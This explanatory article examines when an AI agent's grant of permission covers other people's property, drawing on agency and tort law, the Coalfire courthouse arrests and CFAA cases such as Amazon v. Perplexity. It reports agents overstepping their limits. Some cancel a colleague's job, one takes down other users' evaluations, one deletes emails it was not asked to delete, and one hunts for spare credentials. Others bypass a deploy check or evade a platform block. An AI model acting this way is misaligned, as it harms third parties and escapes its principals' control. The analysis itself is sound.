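# How far an AI agent's permissions extend to other people's property

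## What does it mean for an AI agent to have authority over something?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Much of what it acts on belongs to someone other than the person who gave it the task. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission system in its programming agent, describes a case adapted from an internal log of incidents. A user of a shared computing cluster, a pool of machines on which many people run long programs called "jobs", tells an agent "cancel my job". The agent looks up the jobs on the cluster, picks the one with the closest name, and sends the command to delete it, though that job may belong to a colleague.

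Anthropic gives two separate reasons for blocking the command. The job may not be the one the user meant, and it may belong to someone else who never took part in the conversation.

### Principals, owners and grants

The user here is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Anthropic uses the term only for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Claude should also take third parties' interests into account, but their instructions don't carry the same weight.

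The colleague is one of these third parties and also an owner. An owner is whoever has the right to decide what happens to an asset or, for a computer system, to control access to it. A third-party asset is anything the agent can affect that has an owner other than the principal, such as data, an account, a machine, money or a website. Ownership can be layered, as when the university owns the cluster but the colleague decides whether a particular job keeps running.

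Having an interest in a decision is different from having the right to make it. An agent could weigh the colleague's interest in finishing the job against the user's wish for free machines, and favor either one. If the decision is the colleague's, what ordinarily matters is whether the colleague has agreed, and the agent has nothing to weigh. Zhu and Cai (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They describe an agent system as four parts: the model, the software around it, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. They exclude affected people from the last part because such people can bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

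A grant is the words, settings and conduct by which a principal gives an agent permission. "Cancel my job" is a grant, and so is a ticked box that lets the agent run commands without asking. The scope of a grant is the actions, objects, purposes and times it covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also includes limits on the details that go into a command, such as the job number, and on whether the agent may hand work to other agents. Without such limits, the agent holds a standing power that it can reuse across tasks. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside a user's accounts, argues that permission for one task should not become a general licence to act in the account, and should never exceed the rights the user already has there.

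*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" to mean the resources that someone may access and the effects that they may produce. In this survey, a grant passes part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. On this account, all of the agent's authority comes from the user, so the agent has authority over the colleague's job only if the user had that authority to give and gave it.

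An action outside the scope of the grant is an overreach, even if it causes no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives some threads and deletes a few emails. The threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions, so Emily lost nothing, but the agent still made a decision that she had kept for herself. The opposite error is over-refusal, which is declining, or stopping to ask about, an action that the grant did cover. For example, an agent over-refuses if it insists on confirmation when the user has only one job on the cluster and that job has exactly the expected name.

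### Capability is not permission

Suppose a research group runs all its jobs from one shared account. When the agent sends a command to delete a job, the cluster checks that the command comes from that account and then deletes it. This shows only the agent's capability, meaning what it is technically able to do, with or without permission. It is no evidence of who in the group started the job or which job the user meant.

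Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction for tools. A list of available tools shows what an agent can call, while authorization governs what it may do with them. Zhang and colleagues built this distinction into their test environment by leaving the forbidden action technically possible in every task. They reason that being able to delete the files in its workspace does not give an agent permission to do so. A more capable model does not necessarily have more authority. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials.

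A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to enter. Credentials make it especially easy to confuse capability with permission, because they look like permission. In another case from Anthropic, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task. It searched configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read) for other tokens that might work, without asking the user for access. The agent had permission to do the task but lacked the means to finish it, and it tried to find those means by itself. Anthropic blocks this kind of search because a token that works may exist for a different task.

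### The two permissions

An AI agent needs both its principal's permission and the owner's consent to act on a third party's property, and having one does not mean it has the other.

Less obviously, an owner may allow something that the principal did not authorize. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and to consult a forum about it. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. If the forum accepts posts from any member, its owner has no reason to object, but the user does, because they asked the agent only to consult the forum.

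| | The owner allows it | The owner does not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal granted it | The user tells the agent to cancel a colleague's job, and the colleague has agreed. | The user tells the agent to cancel a colleague's job to free the machines, and the colleague wants it to run. |
| The principal did not grant it | The user asks the agent to consult a forum that any member may post on, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. | The user says "cancel my job", and the agent cancels a colleague's job that the colleague wants to run. |

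In the top right cell, the agent does exactly what its principal told it to do, so reading the instruction more carefully won't help. The running example belongs in the bottom right cell if the job is indeed a colleague's, because both permissions are missing. If the closest match had been another of the user's own jobs, the agent would have made the same mistake about the grant but wronged no outsider. The agent guesses from the name in both cases, so whether it also wrongs an outsider is a matter of luck.

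An owner can consent to a kind of action in advance. The cluster's rules might let any member of a group cancel any of the group's jobs, and the people who run a forum open to posts from all its members have already consented to ordinary posts. Often, though, the owner has said nothing that bears on the action. Someone then has to decide whether silence counts as consent. That requires a presumption, which is a rule that settles a doubtful case unless there is evidence to the contrary.

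One task can also raise both questions several times. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records. It discloses them if it processes them on an outside service, shares them again if it asks another agent to review the draft, and sends the result outside the organisation when it delivers the report. Permission for one of these steps does not establish permission for the next, so an assistant with access to a document may still lack authority to transmit it.

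### Five ways a grant can be unclear

Often nobody can tell from the wording alone what a grant of authority covers. The wording may not specify which action the principal wants, on which object, by what means or for how long, or who owns the object.

An instruction can leave unclear which action it authorizes. "Clean up", for example, can mean list, archive or delete. A user asked Anthropic's programming agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the request was also unclear about which branches it covered. Sometimes an agent can't be sure it has been given an instruction at all, since "can we fix this?" may be a request or just a question.

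An instruction can be clear about the action but unclear about the object. "Cancel my job" is ambiguous if the user has two jobs, or if two people have given their jobs similar names. It can also be unclear how much the object includes. In one task by Zhang and colleagues, a performer asks an AI agent to send the dates of past shows to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sends the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer and an AI model judged the same record and agreed on what had been sent, but the reviewer considered the extra fields outside the permission to send "dates", while the model considered them harmless context.

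An agent can get the object of a request wrong even when the request is worded precisely. Anthropic's system card (a published safety assessment) for the model Claude Mythos Preview reports that a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one specific evaluation on a server. The model took down all similar evaluations by all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The effect on other people was close to that in the cluster case, but here the command went well beyond a specific request.

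People tend to name the result they want and leave the method to the agent. The user may never have considered that the agent might search for spare credentials. In another case from Anthropic, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In yet another, an agent prepared to share a script for debugging through an outside code-sharing service, although the user might have regarded the contents as confidential. These steps are hard to rule out by asking whether they are relevant to the task, because they all serve the user's goal.

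A permission may cover one act, one session or everything until further notice, and whoever grants it seldom specifies which. Anthropic found that its software for reviewing agents' actions sometimes treated one approval as consent to a later, similar action. Zhang and colleagues list expired instructions among the pressures that mislead agents. In these cases an earlier instruction still seems to apply, although the agent could discover that circumstances have changed. Even a current approval may not last until the agent acts, since a user can approve a queued message and then withdraw the approval before the agent sends it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, puts a time limit on every agreed scope, after which the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new scope.

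**Who owns the object.** An agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. Anthropic classes both as honest mistakes about how far an action reaches. The user can settle the other four uncertainties by saying which action they meant, on what, how and until when, but calling a job theirs does not make it theirs. The "my" in "cancel my job" is a description, and it may be wrong because the user has misremembered the name or thinks of the whole group's job as their own.

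### Why language-model agents sharpen the problem

Loose instructions and software with too much access both existed long before AI, but ordinary software's access usually didn't depend on loose instructions. As Zhang and colleagues note, its designers fixed in advance what each role could do, so an operation was either permitted or not. An agent built on a language model receives much of its permission in ordinary sentences, whose meaning depends on context, so it has to work out what it is allowed to do during the task.

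Zhou and Zhang contrast AI agents with conventional systems, in which programmers fix the sequence of operations in code. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and may discover a file or pick a different tool only after seeing earlier results. The principal therefore grants permission before anyone knows what the agent will encounter. Two ways of reaching the same goal can involve different people's property, and permission for one does not necessarily cover the other.

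An agent without that freedom would be much less useful. OpenAI accepts that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that an effective assistant must fill in missing details. It proposes that the user and assistant share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. With an older command-line program, the user on the cluster would have had to find and type the job's number, and a wrong number would have been the user's own mistake. The agent instead finds the number itself, working from a request that does not include it.

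## Can a user permit an agent to act on what someone else owns?

A user usually can't permit an agent to act on someone else's property. A user who has no right to cancel a colleague's job doesn't gain one by telling an agent to do it, and the colleague has the same complaint whether or not the agent was following orders. The user's instruction is enough only if the owner has let the user decide. The owner's permission can be unspoken, though, arising from custom, shared control or an emergency. Separate statutes also govern access to computer systems. The rules below are general and apply to property of any kind.

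### A principal can pass on only what it has

The basic rule comes from the law of sales, where lawyers call it *nemo dat quod non habet*, Latin for "nobody gives what they do not have". Someone who unknowingly pays a fair price for a stolen bicycle ordinarily does not become its owner, because the thief did not own it. The owner can demand the bicycle back, and the buyer has to pursue the thief for the money.

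A user can give an AI agent only the rights the user already has. Singapore Law Watch's outline of agency law describes an agent as, in a sense, an extension of the principal, able to bind the principal to a contract or dispose of the principal's property. Neither power extends to a stranger's property. The same limit applies if the agent hands part of the work to another agent, so permissions can shrink but not grow with each delegation.

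The moral reasoning is similar. An owner who lends out a car temporarily gives up the right to have other people leave it alone. Nobody else can give up that right unless the owner has let them. A neighbour who says "take her car, she won't mind" may be right about what the owner wants, but has not consented for her. Similarly, when a user tells an agent "Dana said I could cancel her job", the agent may have good reason to believe the user, but the statement is only evidence of Dana's consent.

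Sales law makes some exceptions, and several depend on what the owner did. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, an owner who leaves a watch for repair with a jeweller who also sells watches can lose it if the jeweller sells it to an innocent customer. The owner put the watch where customers would take it for stock. Apparent authority works on the same principle, because outsiders may rely on it only if the principal made the agent look authorized. When a user wrongly calls a colleague's job "mine", the colleague has done nothing to create that impression.

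### Why an instruction is no defence against the owner

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US agency law, states in section 7.01 that an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as damaging someone's property) is personally liable to the victim, even if the agent acted with actual authority. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that under section 7.04 the principal is also liable if they authorized the act or approved it afterwards. An owner whose property is damaged on a principal's instructions can therefore sue both the principal and the agent.

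The instruction does affect how principal and agent share the loss. An agent who commits a tort without authority must reimburse the principal for any damages the principal had to pay. According to Saylor Academy, an agent whom the principal directed to commit the tort owes no reimbursement but remains liable to the victim. The *Restatement* requires agents to follow only lawful instructions, so an agent who refuses an unlawful one does not breach the duty to obey.

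Good faith is often no defense either. Conversion is the tort of dealing with another person's goods as if they were one's own. In *Hollins v. Fowler* (1875), a swindler obtained cotton from its owners by fraud and sold it to a firm of brokers, who passed it to a customer and kept only their commission. The brokers knew nothing of the fraud, but Britain's House of Lords held them liable for the value of the cotton. In the California case *Poggi v. Scott* (1914), the new owner of a building was liable for selling some barrels in it as junk, although he didn't know they held a tenant's wine. In both cases, it was enough that the defendants meant to sell or deliver the goods, even if they didn't intend to wrong anyone.

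Whether an honest mistake counts as conversion can depend on how much harm it does. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a companion work on civil wrongs, limits conversion to interference serious enough that the person responsible should pay the full value of the thing. It gives the example of someone who mistakenly leaves a restaurant wearing another guest's hat. They have not converted the hat if they notice on the pavement and take it straight back, but they have if the wind first blows it down an open manhole. Cancelling a colleague's job with no way to recover its results is more like losing the hat than returning it.

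A job on a cluster isn't a physical object, and courts disagree about how far conversion extends beyond physical objects. New York's highest court applied it to electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007). In the same year, the House of Lords refused by three votes to two to apply it to contractual rights in *OBG v. Allan*. The colleague might therefore need a different legal claim. This uncertainty affects the remedy but doesn't give the user a right to cancel the job.

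### What changes when the agent is software

AI systems aren't legal persons, as Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* notes, so nobody can sue the agent itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense, so section 7.01 doesn't apply to it.

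Software cannot commit a tort, but this makes little difference if the user tells it to cancel a colleague's job and it does. The user has acted through a tool, much as if they had typed the command themselves. A court reasoning by analogy with agency law would probably reach the same result, because section 7.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency also covers authorized conduct that would have been a tort if the principal had done it personally.

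Liability is harder to assign if the user says "cancel my job" and the software cancels the colleague's. A human assistant who made that mistake could be personally liable even if the user was not. With software, the owner has to find a person or company at fault, such as a user who set the agent up carelessly or a business that supplied it without adequate checks. Conversion may be a poor basis for a claim against the user, because the user intended to cancel a different job. Joanna Smykowski, an attorney quoted by Live Science, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by saying the AI acted on its own. Her view is plausible, but it doesn't settle how courts would divide the loss among developer, deployer and user.

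Personal liability also gives a human agent a reason to check who owns the property. A broker who may have to pay for stolen cotton will want to know where it came from. An AI agent has no money to lose, so its designers and users have to make it cautious in some other way.

### Permission from custom

Owners allow many things without saying so. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police officers had taken a drug-sniffing dog to the front door of a house. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority of the US Supreme Court, explained that custom gives visitors an implied licence (an unspoken permission) to come up the front path, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody invites them to stay. He wrote that this licence was limited by purpose as well as place, so the officers exceeded it by bringing a trained dog to search for evidence, even though they stood where visitors may stand.

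Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the officers had kept to the path, stayed briefly, and come at an hour when visitors might, and that the custom did not exclude visitors hoping to gather evidence. All nine justices accepted that strangers may approach a front door, but they disagreed about what else the custom covers. A custom for AI agents would have far less history behind it.

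Custom also differs from mere silence. A. John Simmons's *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976) describes a chairman who announces a change to a meeting and asks for objections. The members' silence can count as consent because they know he is asking, have time to answer, and can object easily and without much harm to themselves. A colleague who has never heard of the agent's plan meets none of these conditions, so the agent learns nothing about the colleague's wishes from the lack of an objection to deleting the job.

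Implied licence can help an agent that can't see who owns what, because the agent may rely on a custom that covers a kind of asset, whoever owns it. A visitor may knock on a front door without knowing who lives there, because the custom applies to front doors in general. Similarly, if a cluster shows every member the list of running jobs, an agent may reasonably look at the list without knowing whose jobs they are. Implied licence doesn't extend to deleting a job, because no general custom lets people end each other's work.

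Even for harmless acts, the agent must recognize which custom applies and notice any sign that the owner has withdrawn permission. Pace and volume also matter. People who list an email address for enquiries presumably accept a question from a stranger, but they may not accept hundreds of slightly different questions from an agent trying to work out their lowest price. The customary permission developed around humans, who seldom have the patience to ask so many questions.

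### Permission from necessity

An emergency can justify using someone's property even if the owner objects. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family sailing on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock during a storm. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court allowed the family's claim to go ahead because necessity gave them a right to use the dock and the employee had no right to untie the boat.

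Someone with a right to use another person's dock may still have to pay for damage to it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently, but it made the ship's owner pay because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it damaged the dock. A dissenting judge would have left the loss with the dock's owner, who had agreed to have the ship there and could have foreseen storms.

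Joel Feinberg (1978), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, defends the majority's view that an act can be permitted and still require payment. He imagines a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the hiker, but he still owes the owner compensation. On this view, the owner's rights still matter during the emergency, although they no longer decide whether the act is allowed.

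Necessity in this sense is much narrower than "necessary for the task". Anthropic's agent needed another login token to finish its work, but stopping would only have delayed the user. Suppose a runaway job is filling the cluster's shared disk, everyone's data is at risk, and the agent can't reach an administrator. Pausing that job would be easier to defend, particularly if its owner could resume it later.

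As with a front door, the agent would not need to know who owned the job. But it would need to know what stopping the job might destroy, which is often just as hard to determine. A sailor can roughly judge how much damage a boat might do to the dock it is tied to, but an agent looking at a job's name and disk use may not know whether it is interrupting a trivial test or a month of work.

The steamship's crew worked for an owner who could pay for the dock. An AI agent can't pay anyone, so its principal may owe compensation for a choice that the principal never knew about. An agent that damages property in an emergency therefore has to tell its principal promptly, so that the principal can tell the property's owner.

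### Shared control and the Coalfire case

Sometimes several people can each give permission for the same thing. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that one occupant of a home may let police search the areas that the occupants share. That authority came from joint use of the rooms, so the person consenting did not have to own them. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the court held that one occupant's consent did not justify a search against another who was present and refused. Both cases concern limits on the police, but more generally, people who share a space may each have some authority over it without having authority over every act done there.

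The same problem led deputies to jail two security professionals in Iowa in 2019. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire Labs, a company that organisations hire to look for weaknesses by attempting break-ins. Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired Coalfire to test its security. The contract was worth $75,000, and the physical tests covered three named buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel (Associated Press, 2019).

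According to KrebsOnSecurity, the contract let the testers impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. It forbade them to force doors open or subvert alarms, but both sides later acknowledged that lockpicking was allowed. The *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), by the lawyer Martin Diaz, describes two provisions about hours that were hard to reconcile. One set a period from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time, and the other allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The Judicial Branch didn't want the local police to know about the tests in advance. The testers carried a letter of authorization with the names and phone numbers of state employees who could vouch for them.

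They had already entered the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, and an employee had congratulated them on getting in undetected. Shortly after midnight on September 11, they found a door of the Dallas County Courthouse unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and then opened the latch with a piece of plastic cutting board. When the alarm went off, they waited for the police.

Diaz's account of what followed draws on the officers' body cameras, though he wrote it for the testers' side of a lawsuit. A sergeant called Andrew Shirley, one of the state employees who had signed the letter, and Shirley said he thought it covered the situation. A deputy told the testers they could leave. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, told them the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court, and ordered their arrest within about a minute. KrebsOnSecurity, citing Ars Technica, adds that one contact on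 the letter didn't answer the phone and another doubted the men had permission for physical break-ins.

#### What had the state granted?

The Judicial Branch soon disputed how much it had permitted, saying in a statement quoted by the Perry News that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. At a state senate hearing, summarized in the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), court officials said they had expected the testers to use lockpicks only to reach secure areas under the Judicial Branch's control. They also said that tests outside business hours needed approval, which nobody was known to have requested.

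The officials expected a narrower test than their contract described. The contract excluded certain areas inside the Judicial Branch Building but none in the county courthouses. Coalfire had drafted it, and no lawyer for the Judicial Branch had reviewed it. An outside law firm later found misunderstandings, according to another Associated Press (2019) report, and KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* quotes the firm's finding of "disagreements and confusion" about the contracts. Under the written terms, the testers had a strong case that their principal had authorized a physical test of this courthouse, but a weaker case that it had authorized one at that hour.

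#### Could the state consent for the county?

Security Today (2020) reported that local law enforcement believed the state's court administration had no authority to let the testers in. Even a perfectly drafted contract would not have resolved that objection. The sheriff's office provided the building's security, county offices unconnected with the courts occupied part of it, and nobody had told the county about the test. Deputies answering a real alarm at night also faced a risk that the Judicial Branch had not asked them to accept.

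However, the state also had some authority in the building. In the *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts*, Diaz points out that the county had to provide the courts with space there, and that the sheriff himself called the Judicial Branch a "rent-free tenant". A judge chaired the courthouse security committee, which included court and county staff. In 2008 a judge had issued a security order for the building, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from the public areas of all the state's courthouses.

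These facts make it unlikely that the county alone could decide everything about the building, but they don't show that the courts could permit this particular act. A tenant can ordinarily invite guests into its own rooms, but that doesn't necessarily let it authorize strangers to bypass the lock on a shared outer door at midnight. The Judicial Branch's consent was strongest for courtrooms and court records, and weakest for the county's offices and the alarm that brought the deputies.

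A court could have decided this point in the criminal case. The prosecutor first charged the men with third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Burglary in Iowa requires an intent to commit a felony, assault or theft inside, which is hard to prove against people hired to test a building's security. On October 29, 2019, the charge was changed to trespass. Iowa's trespass statute recognizes permission from an owner, a lessee or a person in lawful possession, so permission from the Judicial Branch, as a tenant, might have been enough. The prosecutor dropped the case on January 30, 2020, before any court decided whether it was. In a joint statement with Coalfire, he said that continuing the case would not best serve justice or public safety.

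The testers then sued the county and the sheriff, as Business Record's *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff* reported. They claimed wrongful arrest and defamation, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026. Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, calls the dispute a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch, and says that the legislature had made the Judicial Branch immune from suit. The county therefore paid, although nobody had sought its permission. The settlement supports the testers' complaint about how the sheriff treated them, but it did not establish that the state could consent to the break-in.

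#### What an agent would have seen

The testers were trained professionals with written permission, an address and people to call, yet they misjudged who could give permission. Tom McAndrew, Coalfire's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had assumed the court system owned or controlled the courthouse. But some things belonged to the state and others to the county. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, the Judicial Branch had told Coalfire during a 2015 engagement that it did not control courthouses, but it may not have repeated this in 2019.

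An AI agent could easily miss the same fact if it appeared in a previous conversation or in a document outside the task. The agent might also have fewer clues. The name "Dallas County Courthouse" suggests that a county has some authority over the building, but a shared account on a cluster may not show that its users have divided the jobs among themselves. If the group's written rules let any member cancel any job, the agent can rely on that shared control without identifying the job's owner.

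An agent's reasonable mistake about permission may not protect it, because private law is stricter than the law on police searches. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman with a key let officers into a flat where she no longer lived, and the US Supreme Court held that the search could be lawful if they reasonably believed she still shared control of it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* accepts apparent consent, but only when the owner's own words or conduct create that appearance. Coalfire's letter came from the state, so although it was good evidence of the testers' honesty, it did little to show that the county had agreed.

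## When may an agent enter another party's computer system?

Many countries treat unauthorized entry into someone else's computer system as an offence even if it causes no damage. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to combat hacking. It is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it.

US courts haven't settled how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that when an agent shops through a customer's own browser, the customer probably enters the store's computers and the company that supplies the agent does not. The court didn't decide who enters when the agent runs on that company's machines.

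### Access and authorization

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) lists what a plaintiff must prove in a civil case under the Act. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so. The computer must be one the Act protects, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and the loss must reach $5,000 within a year.

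Access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or a database. Authorization is permission to enter. Someone who opens a colleague's private folder has accessed it whether or not the colleague agreed. If the colleague did agree, the access was authorized.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that his department let him use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because he was entitled to reach that record and his reason for looking made no difference. Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. The majority worried that if breaking rules about purpose violated the Act, it would criminalize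 a great deal of ordinary computer use.

*Van Buren* shows that the CFAA is the wrong law for punishing much of what a visitor does once inside a system. It doesn't show that the owner consents to all of it, since the sergeant's department had not allowed what he did.

A login page is the clearest example of a gate, but in a footnote the Court left open whether contracts and policies can also close a gate or only technical barriers can. Pages that anyone can read without logging in have no gate. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't cover automated collection of such pages. The hard cases for agents arise when a system requires a login.

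Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that courts should judge entry to computers as people judge entry to physical places, by shared understandings of who may come in and how. He argued that a public website is open to everyone, while a password check limits entry to the account holder and people acting for them. In *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), Kerr applies the same test to shared passwords and concludes that someone who is given a password may use it only while acting as the agent of the person who gave it. He compares this to a business owner who gives an employee a house key to feed the owner's pets. The employee has permission to enter only for that purpose, even though the key would open the door at any time.

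### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users who invited their friends to join, and had invitations sent through Facebook. The users had agreed to this. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop, but Power carried on.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The judges thought that, before the letter, Power could reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission to use those computers. After the letter, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and Facebook, which stored that data on its servers.

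The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box to get some jewellery, then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank throws him out and bans him. His friend's permission to take the jewellery doesn't entitle him to come back in, because the bank decides who may enter its building.

A user controls an online account, but another party owns the machines it runs on, as with a job on a university's cluster. Under *Power Ventures*, once the owner of the machines has clearly refused an outside company access, that company may not enter, even if the user has validly given it permission.

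### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. When the Assistant shops on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Comet then requests the next page from Amazon.

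Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to enter the Amazon store, and repeated this afterwards. The companies mainly disagreed about the user-agent string, a line of text with which software can identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would identify the Assistant and so let Amazon block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string to get around the block.

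#### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and, according to Mondaq, required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

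Judge Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, which no court had previously applied to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She had indicated beforehand that the decision was close. Her written order was short, and McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) again calls it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to this technology. The Ninth Circuit paused her injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

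#### The appeal

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Smith's opinion does not address authorization because the panel thought Amazon would probably fail to prove access.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and Smith reads "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so either the user or Perplexity must have accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's; the browser on the user's computer did. In the panel's view, the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

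Smith wrote that *Power Ventures* didn't require a different result, because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were committing a crime, its customers might be accomplices, and the panel doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping this way.

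Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers choose the Assistant's actions, so those actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout, but Safari doesn't decide which products to look at. The panel accepted that the Assistant did more than the browser extension in an earlier case, which only recorded pages Facebook had already sent to the user. It still gave more weight to which machine contacted Amazon than to who chose the steps. That is a reasonable way to read "access" in a criminal law, but it makes the result depend on an engineering detail that most users would never notice.

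Smith expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. The question matters because many agents don't work through the user's browser. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. If a customer gives such an agent the same login and asks it to buy the same item, a machine run by the provider connects to the store's servers. The panel's main reason for saying that the provider did not enter those servers would then no longer apply.

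The panel also left Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Its decision concerned only a preliminary order and did not establish that Amazon had consented to anything.

#### Later rulings

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on September 10 the court left the August decision in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) says that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

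Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

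### Should the provider inherit the user's permission?

Wu, a lawyer, thinks courts should ask for whom the agent was acting, rather than where its software runs. If it was acting for the user, they should presume that the user's authorization extends to the agent's provider. A platform could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own purposes.

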